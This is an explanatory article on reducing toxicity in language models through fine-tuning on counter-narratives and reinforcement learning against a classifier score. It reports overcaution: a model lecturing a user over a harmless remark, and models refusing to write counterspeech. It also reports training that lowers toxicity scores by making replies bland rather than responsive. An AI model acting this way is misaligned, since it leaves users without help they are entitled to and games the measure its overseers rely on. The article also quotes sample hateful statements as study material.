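# Counter-narrative fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for reducing toxicity in language models

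## Toxic output and two explanations for its decline

Detoxification means training or steering a language model to produce less toxic (rude, disrespectful or hateful) text. One method is to fine-tune the model on counter-narratives, which are non-aggressive replies that refute hateful statements with reasons and facts. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a model of human raters' preferences or from a hate-speech classifier. Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023), in *Let the Models Respond*, applied both methods to the same two chat models, using a classifier to provide the reward, and found similar reductions in toxicity. Measured toxicity could fall because the model has learned to answer hateful prompts, or because it has learned to say less.

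### Why models continue hateful text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a large body of text, much of it from the web, and it learns to continue a passage the way similar passages usually continue. More hate is often a likely continuation of a hateful opening.

A model can produce toxic text even when little of its training text is toxic. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) estimated that 4.3% of the training documents for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were toxic, as were 2.1% of those in an open replica of the same collection. They then gave five models of that period the openings of real sentences and generated 25 continuations for each. The models produced at least one toxic continuation for 82 to 90% of the toxic openings and 44 to 60% of the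 non-toxic ones.

Training on conversation data also makes models more likely to agree with offensive comments. For *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers label 2,000 Reddit threads. They found that 42% of human replies to offensive comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to inoffensive ones. They guess that people who disagree mostly stay out of such threads. The two dialogue models in the labelled set, DialoGPT and GPT-3, were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one.

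Post-training is the training that developers give a model after this first stage. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts x with finished replies y, and training lowers the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the model's probability of producing reply y to prompt x. The model learns to imitate the replies in the data.

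In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reply, a reward function r(x, y) scores it, and training raises the average score. Nobody has to supply a good reply as an example, and any reply with a high score serves equally well.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may change a model differently even when they do equally well on the task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning on a model's own output tends to reach solutions whose output probabilities are close to the starting model's, whereas supervised fine-tuning can move them arbitrarily far away.

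Most chat models have already had some post-training before anyone tries to detoxify them. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models, such as Mistral 7B Instruct, produced fewer toxic outputs than their base versions, but that toxic prompts were still highly likely to produce toxic replies. Scalena and colleagues also started from instruction-tuned models, so their results concern the effect of a second round of training.

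### How researchers score toxicity

The usual test set is RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues built it from about 100,000 sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, drawing equally from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about twelve tokens on average, as a prompt for the model under test to continue. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic.

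The scores come from Perspective API, a free online classifier by Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. It scores a short text from 0 to 1, and researchers usually count a text as toxic from 0.5 upwards. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make others leave the conversation. This set-up was still in use in 2026, when *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones using 1,200 toxic prompts from the set and the same classifier and threshold.

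Studies in this area often report two summary figures. The share of toxic completions is the fraction of all continuations that score at or above the threshold. Expected maximum toxicity describes the worst case. For each prompt, the researcher samples several continuations, usually 25, and keeps only the highest score, then averages these maxima over the prompts. The two figures can rank models in opposite orders.

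| Model | Scores of five continuations | Share toxic | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 | 20% | 0.95 |
| B | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.10, 0.10 | 60% | 0.55 |

Model A has the smaller share of toxic completions, but model B has the lower maximum toxicity. A resembles a model that nearly always refuses but occasionally produces something vile, while B resembles one that is often mildly rude. Gehman and colleagues also report toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of the sampled continuations is toxic, and A and B tie on that measure. The maximum tends to rise with the number of samples, so a figure from five samples is not comparable with one from 25. Scalena and colleagues report the share of toxic completions, which does not show how toxic the worst completion is.

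### What the classifier gets wrong

Perspective scores a text without the message it answers. This is a particular problem for counter-narratives, because a refutation often repeats the words it refutes. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested Perspective on hateful statements and on replies by human experts. Its toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the expert replies and missed 37% of the hateful statements, each with a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. Comparing models by toxicity score alone can therefore unfairly favor a model that learns to refuse over one that learns to argue back.

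Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found other, more general weaknesses. These include inflated scores for African-American English and for harmless sentences that name an identity, such as "I am a gay man". They also note that the classifier reads only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 words of English, so the rest of a long reply doesn't affect the score. The service's documentation doesn't mention this limit.

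Gehman and colleagues interpret the toxicity score as a probability of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial mixture, half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real body of text. When Gehman and colleagues judged a sample of 100 GPT-2 outputs themselves, they agreed with the classifier 80% of the time, compared with 88% for human-written text.

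The scores also change over time, because Jigsaw has retrained the model without announcing every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the unchanged prompts of RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and found 11,676 toxic prompts, down from 21,744 in the published version. They also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a large public benchmark, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Toxicity figures are therefore comparable within a study that scored everything at about the same time, but much less comparable between studies.

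Perspective still runs in early December 2026, but its last day of service is 31 December, and Jigsaw will not provide direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to rescore old replies with the tool that first scored them. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets, which will help with historical comparisons but not with new model output.

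Other classifiers can replace Perspective, but they have their own problems. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, had already switched to an open classifier because Perspective was not public and might be discontinued. Agreement between the two was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good, but the result for many texts still depends on which classifier is used. According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier has both fixed versions and a clear definition of what it measures.

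### Engagement and restriction defined

An individual reply engages if it is non-toxic and addresses the content of the prompt, for instance by disputing the claim, correcting part of it or asking for evidence. A reply counts as non-toxic only if a reader who can see the prompt would find it non-toxic, which is a stricter condition than a low toxicity score.

Restriction is a drop in toxicity that occurs because a change to a model makes it say less. The model may refuse, change the subject, shorten its replies until they have no substance, or give stock replies. A short reply can still engage with the prompt, so length alone is not enough to identify restriction.

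Let t be the share of replies that are toxic, e the share that are non-toxic and engage, and n the share that are non-toxic and do not engage. Since t + e + n = 1, when t falls, e + n must rise by the same amount. Under restriction, the increase is in n. For example, if training takes a model from t = 0.30, e = 0.30 and n = 0.40 to t = 0.10, e = 0.10 and n = 0.80, toxicity and engagement both fall by two thirds. The toxicity score measures only the fall in toxicity.

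Five invented replies illustrate what the score leaves out. Each responds to the hateful statement "Migrants are parasites who only come here for the benefits."

| Type of reply | Wording | Likely verdict at 0.5 | Treatment of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "Filthy parasites, the lot of them. Throw them all out." | Toxic | Repeats and extends it |
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | Non-toxic | Leaves it alone |
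| Change of subject | "Travel is so interesting! Have you ever been to Portugal?" | Non-toxic | Leaves it alone |
| Stock disapproval | "This statement is offensive and reinforces harmful stereotypes." | Non-toxic | Condemns it without answering it |
| Specific counter-argument | "Most people on a British work visa can't claim benefits, so benefits are unlikely to be what draws them." | Non-toxic | Disputes it with a fact |

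Four of the five replies would probably pass as non-toxic, but only the last engages with the hateful statement. One way to check this is to put each reply under a different hateful statement, such as one about women drivers. The refusal, the change of subject and the stock disapproval would fit just as well there, but the remark about visas would make no sense.

Scores for real outputs show a similar spread. Scalena and colleagues print replies to a racist remark about Black people's looks. The original model's abusive continuation scored 0.88. After detoxification, one version of the model called the remark offensive and warned about stereotypes (0.13), and another changed the subject to a friendly passage about brotherhood (0.32). Under a different prompt, a one-sentence objection that quoted the insult scored 0.38. These are single examples, but all three detoxified replies scored below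 the threshold, and their scores do not correspond to how fully they answer.

Agreement can also score below the threshold if it is worded politely. "You're right, I see it in my town every day" contains nothing rude, so a classifier that isn't given the prompt has little evidence that the reply is offensive. Baheti and colleagues found profanity in only 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies, and their annotators judged 91% of Reddit replies that agreed with an offensive comment to be offensive. Such replies belong in t, whatever their score. If training produces more of them, part of the measured drop in toxicity is measurement error, which neither engagement nor restriction explains.

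### Refusals that give reasons

Replies that decline and then explain why are hard to classify, and they are now the usual form of refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the replies that did not comply. Of these, 70% gave an ethical reason, 6% cited the model's own rules, and 23% gave no reason. Counting every reason as engagement would therefore classify most refusals as engagement.

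Existing classification schemes have trouble with replies that both refuse and argue back. In *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) sorted replies to risky questions into six categories, including "cannot assist" and "refutes the opinion". Their automatic classifier labelled 9.5% of LLaMA-2's refusals as refutations or something similar, and 16.4% of its refutations as refusals, because the model often did both in one reply. The researchers suggest allowing several labels per reply. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) instead places replies on a scale from direct refusal to full compliance. That suits requests for help, but a hateful statement often contains no request, and a model can decline to join in while still arguing against the statement.

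The solution is to ask separately whether the reply declines and whether its reason bears on the content of the prompt. "I won't agree with that, because generalising about any group is harmful" declines, but its reason doesn't address what the prompt said. Li and colleagues call such a reason a "statement of principle", meaning a moral platitude not adapted to the query. "I won't agree with that, because most people on a work visa can't claim benefits" declines and gives a reason that responds to the prompt's content.

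Some replies are still borderline. *TriEval* (2026) quotes Llama 3 8B declining to write a message telling someone they are worthless. The reply, which received a toxicity score of 0.05, described such words as deeply hurtful and suggested an honest conversation instead. It refers to the content of the request, but the reason it gives would apply to almost any insult. By the definition above, it engages weakly at best, and careful readers could disagree about how to classify it.

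## Fine-tuning a model on counter-narratives

Because supervised fine-tuning works by imitation, its results depend heavily on the written replies in the training data.

### The CONAN datasets

Counter-narratives come from the work of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that train people to answer hate on social media. Their operators reply to hateful posts instead of asking the platform to delete them, partly because deletion attracts charges of censorship. Researchers usually adopt the definition by Schieb and Preuss (2016), which also requires the arguments to be true. The NGOs' guidelines add that replies should not be abusive and should use sarcasm only with care. *CONAN* (Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2019) compares two replies to the statement that Muslims should not exist. "Muslims are human too. People can choose their own religion" is a counter-narrative. A reply that calls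 the writer a stupid, backward idiot disagrees just as firmly, but it is not a counter-narrative because it is abusive.

Chung and colleagues built the first large dataset of expert replies. NGO trainers in Britain, France and Italy wrote short, typical anti-Muslim statements, and at least 111 operators answered them, taking about eight minutes per reply. This produced 4,078 pairs in three languages. The researchers then paired each reply with two paraphrases of the original statement and translated the French and Italian pairs into English, which brought the total above 15,000. The additions contained no new arguments, so the smaller figure better indicates how much a model can learn from the dataset.

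Annotators also labelled the type of each reply. In English, 38% of the labels were for presenting facts, 19% for denouncing the statement, 16% for pointing out hypocrisy and 12% for asking a question. Even expert replies therefore include a fair number that mainly condemn, but most seem to have been specific to the statement they answered. Annotators judged 85% of 20 original pairs clearly connected, compared with 4% of 50 pairs in which the reply was randomly matched with a different hateful statement. Because every statement in the set concerned Muslims, this gap suggests that the replies addressed the particular claim and not just the group.

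The language model GPT-2 wrote much of *Multi-Target CONAN*, a later set that covers several groups. In *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021) first fine-tuned GPT-2 on 880 pairs from 20 NGO experts. GPT-2 then generated new pairs, three trained reviewers kept, corrected or discarded them, and the researchers retrained GPT-2 on everything accepted so far. They repeated this until they had about 5,000 pairs, so a model fine-tuned on the set partly imitates edited GPT-2 output. Over the first four rounds, the share of pairs that reviewers accepted unchanged rose from 1.5% to 10.9%, but the new material became more repetitive. Reviewers described the unchanged pairs as short and stereotyped, with replies such as "you cannot say this about an entire religion". The researchers recovered some variety by giving GPT-2 outside material, including arguments from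 an online debating site.

Some newer datasets attach evidence to each pair. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) lists one with 2,384 entries in Basque, English, Italian and Spanish, each with a hateful statement, a reply and background knowledge.

### DIALOCONAN

Pairs cover a single exchange, but arguments online often go on for several turns. *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering* (Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced DIALOCONAN, which Scalena and colleagues used to fine-tune their chat models. It contains 3,059 dialogues between a hater and an NGO operator, with 16,625 turns in total. All the dialogues are invented, because operators usually work undercover and publishing real exchanges would let anyone find their accounts by searching for the text. The hate targets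 Jews, LGBT+ people, migrants, Muslims, people of colour and women, and each group accounts for 15% to 19% of the dialogues.

Two operators with more than ten years' experience wrote 222 seed dialogues of four, six or eight turns. The researchers then tried 19 strategies for producing more dialogues over three sessions. Three trained annotators edited the results.

| Session | How the draft dialogues arose | Strategies | Turns deleted | Editing effort |
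|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joining existing pairs from Multi-Target CONAN | 7 | 12.4% | 0.18 |
| 2 | Paraphrasing the replies in existing dialogues | 6 | Not allowed | 0.36 |
| 3 | Language models writing the turns | 6 | 40.8% | 0.45 |

Editing effort is the amount of correction relative to the length of the text. Above about 0.4, rewriting the text from scratch is as quick as correcting it. In the first session, the annotators mostly edited the hateful turns to follow from the previous reply and left the replies unchanged.

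The third session shows that models of the time learned little from a few hundred dialogues. Annotators deleted 77% to 85% of the turns generated by versions of T5 (a Google text-to-text model) trained only on the seed dialogues. They deleted 34% to 39% when the training data also included the dialogues from the first session.

Bonaldi and colleagues kept the hateful turns simple and stereotyped to limit misuse, and always gave the operator the last word. The dataset therefore has little of the irony and coded language of real forums. It also has no conversations between an operator and someone who isn't hateful.

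### What minimizing the loss does

Let x be the prompt, meaning the hateful statement and any earlier turns, and let the written reply y consist of the tokens y_1 to y_T. The loss for this example is

L = −Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_<t stands for the part of the reply before token t. This is the quantity −log π(y | x) from the general description of supervised fine-tuning, written out token by token. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Each training step changes the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which raises the probability of the written token at the expense of the alternatives.

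Suppose that q is the distribution from which the written replies come. The average loss is then

H(q) + KL(q ‖ π)

The first term, the entropy of q, depends only on the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from q and is zero only when the two are identical. Minimizing the loss therefore moves the model toward the distribution of the written replies. The loss does not measure toxicity. Toxicity falls if the written replies are milder than what the model would otherwise have produced, but the model is trained to imitate any insults in them as well as the arguments.

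Good data can still lead to dull replies. Suppose ten people answer the same hateful statement. Two write the same stock sentence, and the other eight each write a different, specific argument. A perfectly fitted model gives the stock sentence a probability of 20% and each argument 10%. If the developer samples from the model, 80% of the replies are specific, but if the developer always takes the most probable reply, every reply is the stock sentence.

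### Loss on the reply or on the whole dialogue

A developer also has to choose which tokens count. Let z be the whole dialogue and let m_t be 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest. The loss becomes

L = −Σ_t m_t log π(z_t | z_<t)

If m_t is 1 only in the operator's turns, the hateful turns serve as context and the model learns to answer them. If m_t is 1 everywhere, the model also learns to write the hateful turns and has to rely on the speaker markers to keep the two roles apart. Such a model might answer hate well in a chat but continue it when given half a sentence without markers, as in RealToxicityPrompts.

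Fanton and colleagues trained GPT-2 on both hateful statements and replies because they wanted it to invent both. The risk of misuse is one reason for caution with such models. Tekiroğlu, Bonaldi and colleagues did not release the GPT-2 and DialoGPT versions from *Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech* (2022) because people could have used them to generate hate speech.

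In the third DIALOCONAN session, models also sometimes confused the two roles, writing hate speech where a counter-narrative was due. Annotators moved 8% to 11% of DialoGPT's turns to another position but never had to move any of T5's, even when a single T5 model wrote both sides. Learning both roles evidently doesn't always cause this confusion.

DanielSc4 published the code for the comparison by Scalena and colleagues as *RewardLM*. The code prepares DIALOCONAN dialogues for fine-tuning, but its documentation does not specify whether the hater's turns count toward the loss.

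### Low-rank adapters

Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a d × k weight matrix W, the model uses W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is small. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, A and B together have 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W.

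The loss function stays the same. B usually starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. Removing the adapter restores the original model. The adapter restricts the kind of change training can make to each matrix, but the model can still learn unwanted behavior from the data.

### Stock phrases

The best-documented failure of models fine-tuned on counter-narratives is their use of stock phrases. Tekiroğlu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on Multi-Target CONAN and had two trained annotators rate the replies. The annotators noticed that sentences such as "they are our brothers and sisters" appeared regardless of which group the hateful statement was about. Of the five models, BART had the highest average rating for suitability (3.8 out of 5) but averaged only 2.6 for specificity. Its replies were also nearly three times as repetitive as GPT-2's by a measure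 that counts recurring word sequences.

The method for choosing words also affected the results. Beam search, which looks for the most probable reply, received the best ratings for suitability and the worst for specificity. The three methods that sampled words at random produced replies about half as repetitive as beam search's. A developer who selects a model on suitability alone could therefore end up with one whose replies contain little specific content.

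Counter-narratives are harder to generate for groups missing from the training data. Tekiroğlu and colleagues trained five versions of GPT-2, each without the examples for one group, and tested each on the missing group. The replies shared much less wording with the expert replies than when the training data included the group. Among the five models, the overlap was greatest when the training data included a related group, for example Jews when the missing group was Muslims.

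One possible cause is that the model relies too heavily on the name of the group. In *Weigh Your Own Words*, Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2023) examined attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens, for 200 replies that people had rated for specificity. Replies with more evenly spread attention tended to be more specific (correlation 0.42). They then added a term to the loss that favored even attention, and annotators found the resulting replies more specific, especially for groups missing from the training data. This result supports the explanation better than the correlation alone, though the added term could have helped in some other way.

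### Invented facts

Facts are the most common type of reply in CONAN, so a model trained on such data learns what a factual rebuttal looks like, but not which facts are true. In Fanton and colleagues' study, one GPT-2 draft referred to a rise in hate crimes and then put them "down to 28 percent" since 2014. The reviewer changed this to a near doubling of hate crimes against queer people. In the training loss, a wrong number is just one improbable token among many, and nothing about the error would lead a toxicity classifier to score the two versions differently. Finding such errors requires fact-checking, so the researchers told reviewers to verify every statistic. Training data that includes background knowledge could help if the model also receives reliable evidence when it writes a reply.

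### Lecturing on harmless prompts

If every prompt in the fine-tuning data is hateful, the model gets no examples of when not to object, so it might scold someone who mentions a minority group in an ordinary question. This failure is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, July 2026) reports the nearest case, from a model that was instructed to act as a Reddit moderator but had not had this fine-tuning. When someone wrote "Ahh ya sorry! Forgot about that idiot haha", the model asked them not to use derogatory language about the residents of Saskatchewan.

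In that case, the instruction was enough to produce a lecture. Researchers would have to give the model harmless prompts before and after training and count its unsolicited objections to find out whether fine-tuning makes lecturing more common. Cima and colleagues used only comments that the Perspective classifier had scored as toxic. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data would be an obvious remedy, but the same study shows that the choice of conversations matters.

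### Toxicity from the training data

Cima and colleagues used versions of LLaMA2-13B, an instruction-tuned model, to reply to 128 toxic comments from five political forums on Reddit. They compared 36 configurations, which differed in fine-tuning data and in the context provided with each comment, which could include earlier messages in the conversation and the user's past comments. The fine-tuning data came from Multi-Target CONAN, from a set of replies in which people intervene against hate speech on Reddit, and from ordinary comments and replies in the five political forums.

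Seven configurations went on to a test with human raters. The table gives the results of automatic checks on all 128 replies from each. A reply counts as toxic if it scored above 0.5 on Perspective. It counts as defective if it has fewer than ten tokens, breaks off, or copies at least eight consecutive words from the comment. A reply without moderation wording contains neither an appeal to a norm nor an instruction to the user.

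| Fine-tuning data | Added context | Toxic | Defective | No moderation wording | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 56 |
| None | Conversation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 59 |
| None | Conversation, user history | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 74 |
| CONAN, ordinary Reddit | None | 13.3% | 26.6% | 80.5% | 19 |
| Reddit interventions | User history | 5.5% | 27.3% | 35.9% | 12 |
| CONAN, Reddit interventions | User history | 3.1% | 19.5% | 65.6% | 14 |
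| CONAN, ordinary Reddit | Conversation, user history | 8.6% | 40.6% | 90.6% | 17 |

All four fine-tuned configurations produced some toxic replies, while the three untuned ones produced none. Some of Perspective's flags may have been false positives, but at least one reply was clearly toxic. It justified killing people on the grounds that they would grow up to vote for Democrats.

Ordinary Reddit conversation was the main source of toxic replies. Adding it to the fine-tuning data multiplied the odds of a toxic reply (the probability of a toxic reply divided by that of a non-toxic one) by 4.7. With Multi-Target CONAN alone, 0.8% of replies (one in 128) were toxic, and 13.3% were toxic when Reddit conversation was added. The Reddit data was also more toxic itself, with 19.36% of its pairs above the toxicity threshold, compared with 4.95% of Multi-Target CONAN and 1.46% of the interventions.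 The training data is a better explanation than the model copying the toxic user's style, because replies were toxic less often when the model saw the user's history (7.6%) than when it didn't (9.9%).

Average scores fit this explanation less well. The mean toxicity score was 0.05 for the untuned model, 0.12 after fine-tuning on Multi-Target CONAN, and 0.14 after fine-tuning on the interventions, the cleanest of the three sets. After fine-tuning on both together, it was 0.29. Inherited toxicity accounts for much of the difference in toxic replies, but something else must also raise the average scores.

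The classifier may be part of the reason, since it has trouble with counterspeech. In the earlier study by Tekiroğlu and colleagues, annotators rated BART's replies the most suitable, but those replies also had the highest average Perspective score, at 0.42.

Toxic replies were a smaller problem than replies with little content. Across all configurations, fine-tuning reduced the average length from 73 tokens to 17, and the share of replies that appealed to a norm fell from 96% to 20%. Replies without moderation wording can still be good, because a counter-narrative can dispute a claim without telling anyone how to behave. Cima and colleagues attribute much of the change to the style of Multi-Target CONAN. But some of the short replies had almost no content, such as "I think it's more about the color than anything else". The untuned model instead overused standard moderation phrases, which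 appeared in 90% of its replies.

About 4,800 crowd workers judged replies from the four fine-tuned configurations less relevant, adequate, truthful and persuasive than those from the untuned baseline, but more like human writing. The workers barely agreed with one another, so only the averages are informative. They rated only the 20 most typical replies from each configuration, which happened to exclude all the toxic ones. The ratings therefore probably understate the harm from fine-tuning.

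Some details of the study are inconsistent. Thirty-six configurations and 128 comments make 4,608 replies, but the analysis of failures covers 6,912. The researchers also describe Multi-Target CONAN as having 500 pairs, a tenth of its published size. If they did train on only 500, a larger sample might have produced better replies. The difference between tuned and untuned models is clear enough to hold despite these problems, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

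### Results for small models

Muhammad, Frenda and Abercrombie (2026), in *Counterspeech Generation using Small Language Models*, tested six models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. They combined the English parts of four CONAN datasets, including DIALOCONAN, and fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 9,378 pairs. They compared fine-tuning with prompting the models for counterspeech using zero, one or twenty examples.

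Fine-tuning gave the highest average toxicity, 0.098 on the open classifier Detoxify, compared with 0.046 for prompts without examples. Both figures are low. The six models' individual averages ranged from 0.01 to 0.09 with the no-example prompts, but all were between 0.09 and 0.11 after fine-tuning. One would expect this if the loss was pulling the models toward the same written replies. The researchers don't give a toxicity score for the written replies, which would help check this explanation. They read some of the fine-tuned output and found that certain replies could seem hostile or confrontational.

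Muhammad and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may be unnecessary for this task, but their test of it was limited to a single pass through the data and compressed versions of the models. Prompting also had a drawback, because safety training led some models to refuse. Llama 3.2 refused to write counterspeech in 10.1% of cases in its 1-billion-parameter version and 4.5% in its 3-billion-parameter version, with replies such as "I cannot generate harmful content". The CONAN replies contain arguments rather than refusals, so fine-tuning might reduce this problem, but the study doesn't break down refusals by method.

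Model size made a large difference when 54 people rated replies from models given one example. They judged 81% of the replies from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model relevant and specific, compared with 16% for the smallest model, SmolLM 135M. They also judged that 37% of SmolLM's replies supported the hateful statement. Agreement among these raters was weak too, but the gap between the two models is wide. SmolLM's average toxicity score with the same prompt was only 0.12, possibly because polite agreement with a hateful statement scores low.

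## Reinforcement learning against a toxicity score

In reinforcement learning, whether a model learns to argue or to say less depends largely on which of its own replies score well.

### The training loop

Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a reply y to each prompt x in a batch, sampling from its own probabilities.
2. A reward function gives each reply a number, r(x, y).
3. The training program lowers this number if the reply has become more probable than it was under the starting model, and raises it if the reply has become less probable.
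4. An algorithm changes the weights so that replies with better totals than expected become more probable.

BOINC AI's *Detoxifying a Language Model*, a copy of a guide to Hugging Face's TRL training software, applies this loop to toxicity. The developers chose prompts above a toxicity threshold because training has little to correct when a model rarely writes anything toxic. A hate-speech classifier supplied the reward. To test the models, the developers gave them toxic comments from another dataset and scored 400 replies from each. Mean toxicity fell from 0.188 to 0.092 for a model with 2.7 billion parameters, but only from 0.170 to 0.151 for one with 6 billion, a change no larger than the sampling error. They also warn that the larger models collapsed easily when the learning rate was too high.

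The usual algorithm for the last step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced. A separate learned function estimates how much reward to expect, and the advantage A_t measures how much better or worse the reply turned out, from token t onwards. Let ρ_t be the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote the reply. PPO maximizes the average of

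min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t)

where clip holds the ratio within the given limits. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this form for language models.

Suppose that ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 in a reply that did better than expected. Raising the token's probability improves the objective for that sample only until the probability reaches 0.12. If the reply did worse than expected, lowering the probability helps only until it reaches 0.08. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, it still fully penalizes a change in the wrong direction.

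Clipping limits each update, but many small updates can still take the model a long way from where it began. The KL penalty in the third step limits the total distance. It replaces the reward with

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes two ways to set β: keep it constant, or adjust it during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value.

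Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a divergence in the opposite direction, KL(q ‖ π), which becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to any reply in the data. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning is much smaller for omissions. If the model stopped producing replies that made up half of the starting model's probability and kept the rest in the same proportions, the penalty would be only 0.69β.

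### Human preferences and classifiers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The standard formula for the probability that a person prefers reply a to reply b is

σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the person prefers a. OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-known product of this procedure.

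*Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes RLHF from training without a human in the loop, where an existing classifier acts as the reward model. The rest of the procedure can stay the same. Scalena and colleagues used the second approach, reinforcement learning from model feedback. The feedback can also be a language model's choice between two replies, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI.

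A classifier that reads only the reply can't reward relevance, whereas people who compare replies also see the prompt and can prefer a specific argument to a platitude. Human preferences still don't guarantee replies that engage with the prompt, because raters may like a polite refusal and a reward model only approximates their choices.

### The objective and its optimum

Training tries to maximize

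E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and the model's own replies. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what would happen without the second term. The best possible model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, or on several if they tied. This would be true even of a perfect reward function, because the average reward doesn't measure variety.

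With the penalty, the optimum has a simple formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. For one prompt, choose the probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

subject to their adding up to 1. With a multiplier λ for that constraint, setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

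r(y) − β(log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every reply, the solution is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each reply keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating: the starting model is the prior, and the reward plays the part of the evidence.

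Z(x) cancels when one compares two replies a and b to the same prompt:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude that a slight difference in reward between two replies produces an enormous difference in their probabilities when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is small. They also conclude that two replies with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the starting model, whatever the value of β.

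### An example with three replies

Suppose a model answers a hateful statement with a toxic reply 22% of the time, a bland one 28% of the time and a counter-argument 50% of the time. Bland replies include refusals, changes of subject and stock disapproval. Let β be 1 and the rewards be −2 for a toxic reply, +2 for a bland one and +1 for a counter-argument.

Multiplying each starting probability by exp(r/β) gives 0.22 × 0.135 = 0.03 for toxic replies, 0.28 × 7.39 = 2.07 for bland ones and 0.50 × 2.72 = 1.36 for arguing ones. These add up to 3.46, so the share of bland replies rises to 2.07/3.46, or about 60%. The table also shows the results when bland and arguing replies both earn +1.5, and when β changes.

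| Rewards (toxic, bland, arguing) | β | Toxic | Bland | Arguing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 22% | 28% | 50% |
| −2, +2, +1 | 1 | 0.9% | 59.8% | 39.3% |
| −2, +1.5, +1.5 | 1 | 0.8% | 35.6% | 63.6% |
| −2, +2, +1 | 5 | 12.5% | 35.5% | 51.9% |
| −2, +2, +1 | 0.5 | Under 0.1% | 80.5% | 19.5% |

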